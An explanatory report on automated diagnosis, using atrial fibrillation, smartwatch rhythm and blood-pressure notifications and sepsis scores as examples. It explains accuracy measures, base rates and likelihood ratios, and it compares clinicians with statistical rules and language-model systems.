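# Automated diagnosis and the authority of clinical judgement and patient testimony

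## Who contributes what to a diagnosis

A medical diagnosis explains a patient's health problem, and clinicians use it to decide on treatment. They have traditionally based it on what the patient tells them and on their own observations and judgement, with the help of laboratory tests and scans. Automated diagnosis adds software to this work. For example, a smartwatch can check its wearer's pulse for irregular rhythms, and a program in a hospital's record system can estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. The software's output often agrees with the patient and the clinician. When it contradicts one of them, somebody has to settle which source to believe, who makes the decision, and who is responsible if the decision turns out badly.

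In this report, patient testimony means what patients say about their symptoms, history and circumstances, intending to be believed. Clinical judgement is a clinician's own conclusion from history, examination, tests and experience. An algorithmic reading is any software output about a patient's condition, such as a measurement, alert, risk score, classification or proposed diagnosis.

### One diagnosis, from complaint to treatment

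*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and ask whether they know enough. If not, they repeat the cycle. They gather information by interviewing and physically examining the patient, running tests, and consulting other clinicians.

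The example here is atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. Its main danger is that blood can clot in those chambers and cause a stroke. The patient is fictional, but the steps follow *Atrial fibrillation* (2021), the guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

A woman of 68 with high blood pressure notices that her heart sometimes flutters. She is the first to assess the symptom, and at this point only she can decide whether to tell a doctor. In the consultation she supplies facts that nobody else has, such as when the fluttering began, how long it lasts, whether she has felt faint and which medicines she actually takes. NICE tells clinicians to feel the pulse by hand when a patient has complaints such as palpitations, breathlessness, dizziness or chest discomfort. The fluttering is a symptom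 because the patient reports it, whereas an irregular pulse is a sign because the clinician finds it on examination. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Has sufficient information been collected?* makes this distinction between symptoms and signs.

An irregular pulse is not enough for a diagnosis, because harmless extra beats can feel much the same under the finger. NICE requires a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the chest and limbs. That recording may look normal, because in many patients the disorder comes and goes. Clinicians then use the woman's testimony a second time, to choose the next test. If her episodes are less than 24 hours apart, NICE recommends a portable monitor for a day. If they are further apart, she needs a recorder for long enough to capture one. If a patient misjudges how often the fluttering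 happens, the recording may therefore look normal even though she has the disorder.

The doctor uses clinical judgement throughout the diagnosis, starting with several possible explanations (an overactive thyroid, anxiety, extra beats, atrial fibrillation), considering what findings to expect from each, and narrowing the list. Testing also depends on judgement, because somebody orders a test on a suspicion and somebody interprets the result in the light of the history. According to the National Academies, the laboratory's analysis is the stage least prone to error, and mistakes are more likely in choosing the test and interpreting its result.

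If the ECG shows atrial fibrillation, the doctor estimates the risk of stroke with a points score called CHA2DS2-VASc. The woman gets one point each for her age band, her sex and her blood pressure. NICE advises clinicians to offer an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clotting less likely, to patients who score two or more, after weighing their risk of bleeding with a second score, ORBIT. The doctor and the woman then discuss both results and her preferences, and she decides whether to take the drug. When software calculates the two scores, this ordinary consultation includes two algorithmic readings, neither of which involves machine learning.

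Clinicians can start treatment before they are certain of a diagnosis. According to the National Academies, whether this is justified depends on how certain the clinician is, the possible benefits and harms of the treatment, and the benefits and harms of investigating further. A doctor may give antibiotics after a tick bite without knowing whether the patient has an infection. When a doctor suspects a clot in the lung, even a modest probability is enough to justify treatment, because delay can kill. The same probability can therefore justify treatment for one disease but only another test for a different one.

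### Five kinds of system

Software can enter this cycle at almost any point. Medical software usually takes in data and passes a result to a user without touching the patient, as the IMDRF (2016), a forum of the world's medical device regulators, noted in a draft document. The effect of that result varies. Software informs when it supplies a fact or an estimate, and recommends when it proposes a diagnosis or a next step. It sorts when it changes the order in which clinicians see patients or look at images, and acts when it starts, stops or blocks something without waiting for a person.

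Consumer wearables record signals from the body, such as pulse and movement, and give the wearer a measurement or a notification. Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use* describe a typical feature, which analyses pulse data recorded while the wearer is still and sends a notification only after several readings suggest atrial fibrillation. Apple calls these notifications "potential findings, not a complete diagnosis", and warns that the absence of one does not rule out disease, because the watch does not monitor continuously. The US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), likewise defines the device type as one "not intended to provide a diagnosis" in its *De Novo Classification Request for Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* (2018). Although the notification is not a diagnosis, it goes to a layperson who may feel well, and it can start the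 diagnostic cycle that a complaint would otherwise have started.

Alerts and risk scores in the health record are forms of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations (a later section covers the narrower legal definitions). *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists diagnoses, laboratory results and medication choices among the inputs. The output may be an allergy warning or a score for the risk of deterioration based on changes in vital signs. Most older systems follow rules that people wrote, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Machine-learning systems derive a pattern from past cases, and often nobody can state the resulting rule in a sentence.

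An allergy alert makes a recommendation. A deterioration score provides information, and it also sorts patients when nurses use it to decide whom to visit first. Some hospitals let certain alerts act directly by blocking an order. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts* distinguishes active support, such as alerts, from passive support, such as ready-made sets of orders. A default dose on an order form also influences the prescriber without displaying a message.

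Image and signal classifiers analyse X-rays, scans, photographs or heart tracings. They make up a large part of the market. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) puts the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices at more than 1,300, nearly 80 percent of them for imaging. Products that work on the same images can have very different outputs. Detection software informs the radiologist by highlighting suspicious areas on a mammogram or chest X-ray, as RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* explains. Triage software sorts images by flagging urgent ones for review and, according to the FDA, passes on nothing else from its analysis. The US rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, adds that it does not direct the user to a particular spot, so the radiologist learns that a scan may be urgent but has to find out why. Software that helps with the diagnosis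 itself comes closer to recommending, and has a separate US category, described in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*.

Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Those that propose diagnoses to clinicians take in a written case and put out a list of possible diseases, a probability or a suggested test. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, describe a research system, ACTMED, whose steps resemble the cycle above:

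1. The model estimates the probability that the patient has the disease.
2. For each test still available, it generates several results that such a patient might plausibly get, and estimates the probability again under each.
3. The system averages how far the probability would move. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the old and new probabilities are the same and grows as they separate.
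4. It divides that average by a term for the cost of the test, and proposes the test with the highest value.
5. The clinician reviews the proposal, carries out the test and enters the result, and the process repeats until no remaining test would shift the estimate enough to matter.

A test is worth a good deal if its result would move the estimated probability of disease from 30 percent to 5 or 80 percent, but almost nothing if the estimate would stay near 30 percent whatever the result. ACTMED recommends tests on this basis, and the clinician can refuse its recommendations.

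Chatbots used by patients may run on the same language models. They respond to whatever the patient types, perhaps with a photograph or a laboratory result, by giving an explanation in everyday words, often with possible causes and advice on whether to see a doctor. They inform patients, and they also make a recommendation when they advise waiting or going to hospital. Unlike the other systems, they involve no clinician. A doctor who writes up a case has usually examined the patient and chosen which details matter, whereas a patient who consults a chatbot chooses the details alone and can follow its answer without anyone checking it.

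Diagnostic systems differ in how much they leave for a human to decide. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that US doctors use to report their services, and its *CPT Appendix S* classifies software on this basis, in a revision that its editorial panel accepted in May 2026. Assistive software presents relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. Autonomous software draws the conclusion itself, at one of three levels. At Level I, a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, and there must be a reasonable opportunity to do so. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes. A language model that names a diagnosis for a doctor to accept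 or reject would fit Level I.

### Measures of accuracy

The ground-truth label is the answer that developers or researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. For atrial fibrillation, it usually comes from an ECG. NICE's *Recommendations for research* (2021) calls the 12-lead ECG the gold standard for judging phones, home monitors and manual pulse checks. For a shadow on a scan, the label might be a specialist's opinion or the result of a later biopsy. Scoring a model against specialists' opinions can show at most that it agrees with specialists, including where they are mistaken.

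In a hypothetical example, a device gives each of 100 patients a positive or negative reading for atrial fibrillation.

| | Has atrial fibrillation | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reading | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Negative reading | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition, here 10 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device flags, here 9 of 10, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, or 80 percent. Many devices compute a number and give a positive result when it is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more of the sick but also more of the healthy, so it usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

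Patients with a positive reading want to know something else, namely how likely it is that they have the condition. The positive predictive value, the share of positive readings that are correct in the group tested, answers that. Here it is 9 of 27, or one in three, although the device catches nine cases in ten. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

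With the figures from the table, this gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), again one third. If the same device is used on 100 patients of whom 50 have the disorder, it flags 45 of them correctly and 10 of the others wrongly. The positive predictive value rises to 45 of 55, about 82 percent, because the disorder is more common in this group.

People easily overlook this, and the National Academies list the mistake, base-rate neglect, among the biases that affect diagnosis. One of their examples is pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that typically causes headache, sweating and a rapid heartbeat. A clinician who sees all three in a patient with high blood pressure may overestimate the chance of the tumour, because the symptoms fit it well and the clinician overlooks how rare it is. The same arithmetic applies to clinicians and machines, because a symptom or physical sign has a sensitivity and a specificity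 just as a blood test does.

Calibration applies to systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. A risk score is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it assigns a 20 percent risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the condition. This is separate from the ability to distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't. A program that gave everyone in the table a risk of 10 percent would be perfectly calibrated for the group but useless for choosing whom to examine. Another might rank every patient correctly but report double their actual risk, which would lead doctors to treat too many people. The National Academies use "calibration" differently, to mean a clinician's growing awareness of their own accuracy through feedback on how their cases turned out.

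### Being right, deciding and answering

Arguments about automated diagnosis often conflate three questions. These measures help answer one of them: which source is more likely to be right? This is a factual question that can be answered by comparing the sources on the same patients against the same label, and the answer can change from one task to the next. An ECG is a better guide to the fictional patient's heart rhythm than her own impression, but she is the better source on whether she felt faint.

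Greater accuracy does not settle who is permitted to decide. The woman may refuse the anticoagulant even if her doctor is right about the stroke risk, since she is the one who would suffer any bleeding. Two equally accurate programs may be at different levels of the AMA's scheme because only one requires a doctor's consent. In the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Dr. Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the scheme, expects even autonomous devices to remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". Someone could accept this claim about authority while believing that the device is right more often than the physician.

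Responsibility for the outcome means owing the patient an explanation, and bearing the blame or paying compensation. NICE largely keeps this responsibility with whoever has the power to decide. Its recommendations are not mandatory, and it states that they do not override the clinician's responsibility to decide according to the patient's circumstances. With software, responsibility and the power to decide can fall to different people. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept an alert within seconds, and the order then carries the doctor's name, although a manufacturer built the model and a hospital committee chose the threshold.

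The following sections address these questions in order, starting with the value of a wearable reading or a risk score as evidence, alone and combined with other findings.

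## What a wearable reading or an algorithmic score is evidence of

A reading is evidence for a disease if people with the disease are more likely to get that reading than people without it. How much more likely depends partly on whether the software measures, classifies or predicts. A watch that shows a pulse of 88 measures something happening now. Software that labels a heart trace "atrial fibrillation" classifies it into a category that people defined beforehand. A score that puts a patient's risk of deterioration at 20 percent predicts an event that may never happen. Many products do more than one of these in sequence, so an error in the measurement carries through to the classification or prediction.

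### Errors in measuring, classifying and predicting

Watches usually measure the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and uses an optical sensor to record how blood volume changes with each beat. Movement disturbs this signal, so the rhythm software from Apple and Google's Fitbit analyses the pulse only while the wearer is still, and it can miss a disorder that comes on during activity. Some devices are also inaccurate. *A Smartwatch or Just a Watch?* (López-Ortiz, García-Chico and colleagues, 2025) compared a low-cost watch with reference devices in 100 people and found significant differences in blood pressure, heart rate and blood oxygen. A later section covers the rules for wellness devices, which determine whether a regulator checks such figures before a watch goes on sale.

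Errors in classification often come from the thresholds developers choose. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, Apple's algorithm required at least five of six consecutive one-minute pulse recordings to be irregular within 48 hours, while Fitbit's required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. Cardiologists in the Fitbit study counted atrial fibrillation on an ECG once it had lasted 30 seconds. A ten-minute episode therefore met the cardiologists' definition but could not trigger a Fitbit notification. *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* reports a trial of another watch system in stroke survivors. Six participants had atrial fibrillation, and none had an episode as long as 30 minutes.

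Predictions are harder to check because treatment can prevent the predicted event. If a doctor sees a high score and treats the patient in time, the patient may not deteriorate, and the score will then look like a false alarm in the record. A model can also lose accuracy when a hospital with different patients or routines adopts it.

### How far a reading should move an estimate

Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch whose alert for atrial fibrillation has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent. These figures are invented for illustration.

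| | 0.5 percent have the disorder | 5 percent have the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers with the disorder | 50 | 500 |
| True alerts | 40 | 400 |
| False alerts | about 50 | about 48 |
| Positive predictive value | about 44 percent | about 89 percent |

Young wearers might resemble the group in the middle column, where more than half of alerts are false even though the watch wrongly flags only one healthy person in 200. In an older group where the disease is ten times as common, almost nine in ten alerts from the same watch are correct.

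For a single patient, likelihood ratios make the calculation easier. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.80 ÷ 0.005, or 160. A person with the disorder is thus 160 times as likely to get an alert as a person without it. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of patients whom the watch misses divided by the specificity, here 0.20 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.2. Each ratio multiplies the odds of disease, which are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not:

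odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

From the history and examination of a patient with palpitations, a doctor puts the probability of atrial fibrillation at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. If the watch gives an alert, the odds rise to 40 and the probability to about 98 percent. If the reading is normal, the odds fall to about 0.05 and the probability to about 4.8 percent, so roughly one such patient in 21 still has the disorder. Whether that is low enough to stop investigating depends on how much a missed case would harm the patient.

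That calculation assumes the watch had a fair chance to detect the disorder. A recording made between episodes will look normal whether or not the patient has it. If the recording had only a one-in-four chance of covering an episode, the watch would flag only 20 percent of patients with the disorder, and the normal reading would lower the probability that this patient has it from 20 percent to about 17 percent. If the recording covered no episode at all, that probability would stay at 20 percent.

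A normal ECG taken while the patient felt palpitations is good evidence that atrial fibrillation did not cause them, though it does not show that the patient felt nothing. A normal ECG from a day without symptoms is much weaker evidence, so the doctor needs to ask whether the patient felt palpitations during the recording.

Clinicians can multiply likelihood ratios together only if the readings are independent, given whether the patient has the disease. Two alerts from the same watch usually are not independent. Harmless extra beats that set off the first may well set off the second, and multiplying by 160 twice would then produce near-certainty from what is effectively one piece of evidence. An ECG is a more useful second test because it does not rely on the pulse.

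### Studies of rhythm notifications

Much of the evidence on real watches comes from two very large studies, each paid for by the device's manufacturer. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, recruited Apple Watch users who reported no history of atrial fibrillation. Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*, did the same with Fitbit users. When the software detected an irregular pulse, the researchers arranged a remote consultation and posted the wearer an adhesive patch that recorded an ECG for up to a week.

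| | Apple Watch | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Median monitoring time | 117 days | 122 days |
| Notified of an irregular pulse | 2,161 (0.52 percent) | 4,728 (1 percent) |
| Returned a usable patch | 450 | 1,057 |
| Atrial fibrillation on the patch | 34 percent | 32 percent |
| New detections during patch wear that matched atrial fibrillation on the ECG | 72 of 86 (84 percent) | 221 of 225 (98 percent) |

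In the last two rows, the patch confirmed the disorder in only a third of the people who wore it, yet the devices' detections while they wore it were nearly always right. Part of the reason is that Apple Watch users put on their patches an average of 13 days after the notification, and Fitbit users a median of nearly 19 days after. Stanford Medicine (2019), whose researchers led the Apple study, pointed out that an intermittent disorder can easily fail to appear in a later week of recording. A clear patch recording therefore does not prove that the notification was false, and 32 or 34 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share of notified people who had the disorder.

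The higher figures are probably too high, as Lubitz and colleagues acknowledge. They come only from people the software had already flagged once, so the base rate was far higher than among watch owners generally. Neither figure applies directly to someone who has just received a first notification. The right figure for that person probably lies between them, but even that is uncertain because fewer than a quarter of the people notified returned a usable patch, and those who did may have differed from the rest.

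The studies provide even less evidence about missed cases, because people without a notification received no patch. Among the Fitbit users who wore one, the software detected about 68 percent of those who had atrial fibrillation during the week they wore it. In the survey at the end of the study, a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation was reported by 454 people who had received a notification and 2,363 who had not. These diagnoses were self-reported, only about half the participants answered, and some diagnoses may have come after the monitoring ended. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat the absence of a notification as proof that the wearer is healthy.

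Smaller studies can make a device look better than it would be in ordinary use. *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions*, a meta-analysis, pooled four studies and found a sensitivity of 94 percent, a specificity of 95 percent and a positive predictive value of 87 percent. At that sensitivity and specificity, the predictive value would reach 87 percent only if about a quarter of the people tested had atrial fibrillation. In a young group where 0.5 percent have it, only about 9 percent of positive readings would be correct. The stroke-survivor trial also found a specificity of 95 percent, but a sensitivity of only 60 percent. The device detected three of the five patients with atrial fibrillation, and with so few patients the true sensitivity could be much higher or lower.

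A randomised trial can show whether giving people a watch leads to more diagnoses. In *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) assigned 437 Dutch patients, all aged 65 or over and at raised risk of stroke, to wear a watch for six months or receive standard care. Doctors newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6 percent of the watch group and 2.3 percent of the standard-care group. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, 57 percent of the cases in the watch group caused no symptoms, so patient testimony would not have revealed them.

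In this trial, participants recorded an ECG on the watch when they had symptoms or received a notification, trained nurses checked it within 24 hours, and a cardiologist reviewed suspicious traces. Of 37 patients with at least one ECG initially labelled as atrial fibrillation, 20 had it. The increase in diagnoses is convincing, but the trial was too small to show whether earlier treatment prevented strokes. All diagnosed patients started anticoagulants, which can cause bleeding, so more diagnoses do not necessarily mean better health.

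### Blood-pressure notifications

High blood pressure is far more common than atrial fibrillation and rarely causes symptoms. In September 2025 the FDA cleared a feature that lets some Apple Watches notify wearers of possible hypertension. According to Apple (2025), the watch, which has no cuff, takes 60-second pulse recordings about every two hours while the wearer is awake and still. Software trained partly on readings from home cuffs scores each recording for the risk of hypertension, averages the scores over 30 days, and notifies the wearer if the average passes a threshold. The watch does not give a blood-pressure figure.

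Apple tested the feature on people without a known diagnosis, who wore the watch and measured their own blood pressure with an upper-arm cuff twice a day for 30 days. Of the 2,229 people enrolled, 1,863 provided enough data, and 585 of these had hypertension according to the cuff readings. The watch notified 241 of the 585, a sensitivity of 41.2 percent, and sent no notification to 92.3 percent of those without hypertension. Apple had chosen a threshold that kept false alarms low, accepting that it would miss more cases. Sensitivity was 54 percent for the more severe stage of hypertension and 30 percent for the milder one.

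These results correspond to a positive likelihood ratio of 5.35 and a negative one of 0.64, as AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* reports. A notification is thus moderately strong evidence, and the absence of one is weak. Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania used a national survey to work out what this would mean for American adults unaware of having high blood pressure. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood* (2026) gives these probabilities of hypertension:

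| Group | Before any reading | After a notification | After no notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14 percent | 47 percent | 10 percent |
| 60 and over | 45 percent | 81 percent | 34 percent |
| Hispanic adults | 24 percent | 63 percent | 17 percent |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36 percent | 75 percent | 26 percent |

A person over 60 who gets no alert from the watch still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension. The researchers worry most that such people will skip an ordinary cuff measurement. The differences between ethnic groups come from how common undiagnosed hypertension is in each group, and do not show that the sensor works better on some people than others.

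The table may also look more precise than it is. Its figures match those from applying a single pair of likelihood ratios to everyone, but Apple found higher sensitivity and lower specificity in older and heavier people. The probabilities for people over 60 could therefore be somewhat off, even if the general pattern holds. In any case, the next step is a cuff measurement, first in the surgery and then at home or with a portable monitor.

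### Differences by skin tone

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light that optical sensors rely on. The best-known effect is on pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in hospital patients. When the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, which looks acceptable, the blood test showed a saturation below 88 percent for 11.7 percent of readings in Black patients and 3.6 percent in white patients. A reading in that range was therefore weaker evidence of adequate oxygen for a Black patient, and a treatment rule with one cut-off for everybody would miss low oxygen more often in Black patients.

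Efforts to correct bias in oximeters have concentrated on how manufacturers test them. In January 2025 the FDA proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers test medical oximeters on more people and a wider range of skin tones. Better testing can expose a biased device before it reaches hospitals, but it doesn't correct the oximeters already in use.

There is less evidence on how skin tone affects the accuracy of watches. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* criticises the Fitbit study for checking accuracy by age but not by racial group, although the device depends on PPG. Apple reports that its own analysis of its blood-pressure feature found no clinically meaningful difference by race or skin tone after adjusting for age, weight and other factors. About 12 percent of the people in that analysis had one of the two darkest skin types.

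### Anxiety and extra consultations

A notification has effects even when it is wrong. Of the 1,376 notified Apple Watch users who returned a survey after 90 days, 57 percent had contacted health care providers outside the study. Stanford Medicine's figure, which includes contacts with the study's own doctors, is 76 percent. That may be a good result, since the notification is meant to prompt people to seek advice, but the study had no comparison group and no count of unnecessary consultations.

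In the Fitbit study, 1,124 participants reported stress or anxiety from taking part. That is 0.25 percent of everyone enrolled, but nearly all enrollees never received a notification. If all 1,124 had received one, the rate among people notified would have been about 24 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the published total.

*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* followed 86 people who had contacted its researchers about an irregular heartbeat alert, five of whom were found to have atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 people the researchers reached to ask about the alerts, 34 percent reported mild anxiety and 8 percent moderate anxiety. Most of the alerts came from home blood-pressure cuffs, so the results may not apply to watches. People who contact researchers about an alert may also be more worried than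 those who ignore it.

In the Dutch trial, about 6 percent of the watch group visited an emergency department, against 8 percent of the control group. This is a little reassuring, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Nurses also checked the patients' recordings within a day, a service most watch owners do not have.

### Models that learn from clinicians

Watch software and hospital software often learn from different kinds of labels. Apple compared its blood-pressure notifications with cuff readings, which do not depend on whether a doctor suspected hypertension. A hospital model may instead learn from clinicians' diagnoses in past records. If those clinicians regularly missed a disease in young women, the records would label many sick young women as healthy. The model would then learn to give similar patients low risk scores, and testing it against the same records would not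 expose the problem.

Clinicians' opinions can also enter through the data a model uses to make predictions. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a blood test for lactate, take blood cultures and ask nurses to check the patient more often. All of this appears in the record before any result comes back. Since patients who get these orders have sepsis more often than others, a model can make good predictions from the orders alone. A high score may then reflect little more than the doctor's suspicion.

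*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual checks do not detect when a model relies on a doctor's existing suspicion. Developers already look for leakage, where a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code written days later. A lactate order passes this check because it was already visible when the software calculated the score. But the order would not have been there before the doctor became suspicious, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

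The article is a viewpoint that presents no new data and relies on earlier studies. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) examined about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Yang and colleagues report that models using only administrative data and records of what the care team did came close to the published performance of models with the full record. The simpler models had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. Prasad and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a sepsis model relying on tests may lack its most important data until somebody suspects sepsis and orders those tests.

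Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of a widely used sepsis score from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems. They measured its performance by the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, which means the score was of no use for telling patients apart before clinicians showed any sign of recognising the disease.

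That drop does not measure exactly how much the model's performance depended on clinicians because, as Yang and colleagues caution, leaving out later predictions also changes the mix of cases being compared and how common the outcome is among them. The problem also does not affect every model equally. An updated version of the Epic score had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 over the whole period before sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Even if the newer model learned from clinicians' orders, the predictions it made before those particular orders evidently still ranked patients well.

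Yang and colleagues propose that developers state when clinicians are meant to use a model and test it with only the information available at that point. For a model meant to warn clinicians early, developers would choose a recorded action, such as the first order for cultures, to mark when clinicians noticed the problem, and count only predictions made before it. They would repeat the analysis with other markers, because none is exact. For example, a worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure more often an hour before anyone orders a test, and the model can use the extra measurements.

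The stronger claim that a model detected a change in a patient's condition before the staff did would need an independent standard. In one example from the article, reviewers assess a patient three days after pancreatic surgery using only the observations, drain fluid and laboratory results available by 6 a.m., without knowing whether complications followed. Developers would compare the model's output with the reviewers' assessments and check whether its warning came before the hospital team's first recorded response. The method is sensible, but it would take a lot of expert time, and reviewers working from records cannot see what a nurse saw at the bedside.

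This problem arises in practice when clinicians combine a score with their own opinion. If a patient has a 10 percent chance of sepsis and a doctor's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 4, the suspicion raises the probability to about 31 percent. A high score that also has a ratio of 4, and is independent of the suspicion, raises it to 64 percent. But if the score is high only because the doctor's suspicion led them to order a lactate test, the probability should stay at 31 percent, because treating the score as confirmation would count the same suspicion twice.

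A score based on clinicians' behaviour can still be useful to someone else. A doctor who has just come on shift may not know that nurses have been checking a patient every half hour, and a high score can alert the doctor to their concern. The score can also help a hospital rank patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis. A doctor who has placed an order learns more from a score calculated before the order, or from a new laboratory result, than from a score that rose afterwards.

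## Whether clinicians, machines or the two together diagnose better

Psychologists were comparing clinicians with formulas decades before machine learning reached hospitals. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each, experts and a statistical rule made predictions about the same people. The experts used their judgement, while the rule applied a fixed formula that always gave the same answer for the same facts. In nearly every comparison the rule did at least as well as the experts.

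By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), nearly 100 comparisons had produced much the same result. One used a personality questionnaire to separate patients with psychosis from those with what psychiatrists then called neurosis. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right for 70 percent of 861 patients. The 29 human judges averaged 62 percent, and the best reached 67. William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

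The tasks in this research were narrower than diagnosis as a whole. Many were predictions about behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would pass a course, and others concerned psychiatric categories or the course of an illness. Somebody had already collected the facts, and the possible answers were fixed in advance. The findings are good evidence that formulas combine known facts more consistently than people do. They don't show that a formula can decide what to ask a patient or which diseases to consider. Language models attempt both, so they needed new comparisons.

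### Language models and physicians on the same cases

In June 2026 *Nature* published a test of MIRA, a language-model system developed by a team at Dresden, Heidelberg and other institutions. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record, where it can take a history, order tests, prescribe drugs and admit patients. It has more than 85,000 options to choose from, according to The Decoder. The researchers ran it on 574 past emergency cases from a public database of American hospital records, covering eight diagnoses. Ten physicians worked through 311 of the same cases.

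MIRA diagnosed 87.8 percent of those 311 cases correctly and the physicians 78.1 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. NDTV also gives 78.1 percent for the physicians but 87.1 percent for MIRA, which makes MIRA's lead 9 percentage points instead of 9.7. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that MIRA matched or beat the physicians on many of the conditions but not all.

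The natural answer key for past cases like these is the diagnosis the hospital eventually recorded. A high score therefore means agreement with doctors who had treated the patient and seen how the illness developed. The physicians in the study had no such advantage, and they couldn't see or examine anyone. The comparison is fair in that both sides worked from the same records, but it tests physicians in unfamiliar conditions and on only eight diseases. MIRA ran on language models from 2024, so newer ones might well score higher on the same cases.

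A second paper in the same issue tested AMIE, a Google system that manages simulated patients over several visits. AMIE performed about as well as a panel of primary-care physicians and followed clinical guidelines more closely. Neither paper measured patient outcomes, since no patient received care from either system.

MIRA worked alone, but Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied physicians working with a model. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases drawn from real patients and an hour to work on them. The model was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such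 as medical reference sites, then consulted the model and could revise their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75 percent |
| Physicians who consulted the model after answering | 82 percent |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85 percent |
| The model alone | 87 percent |

A score of 85 percent here means 85 percent of the available marks, not that physicians diagnosed 85 percent of the cases correctly. Physician graders, who did not know whether an answer came from a person or the model, marked each case out of 19 for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Only the final diagnosis had a correct answer fixed in advance, and the graders judged the rest by their own expertise. They agreed closely with one another, but thorough written reasoning scores well on a rubric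 of this kind, and language models produce it easily.

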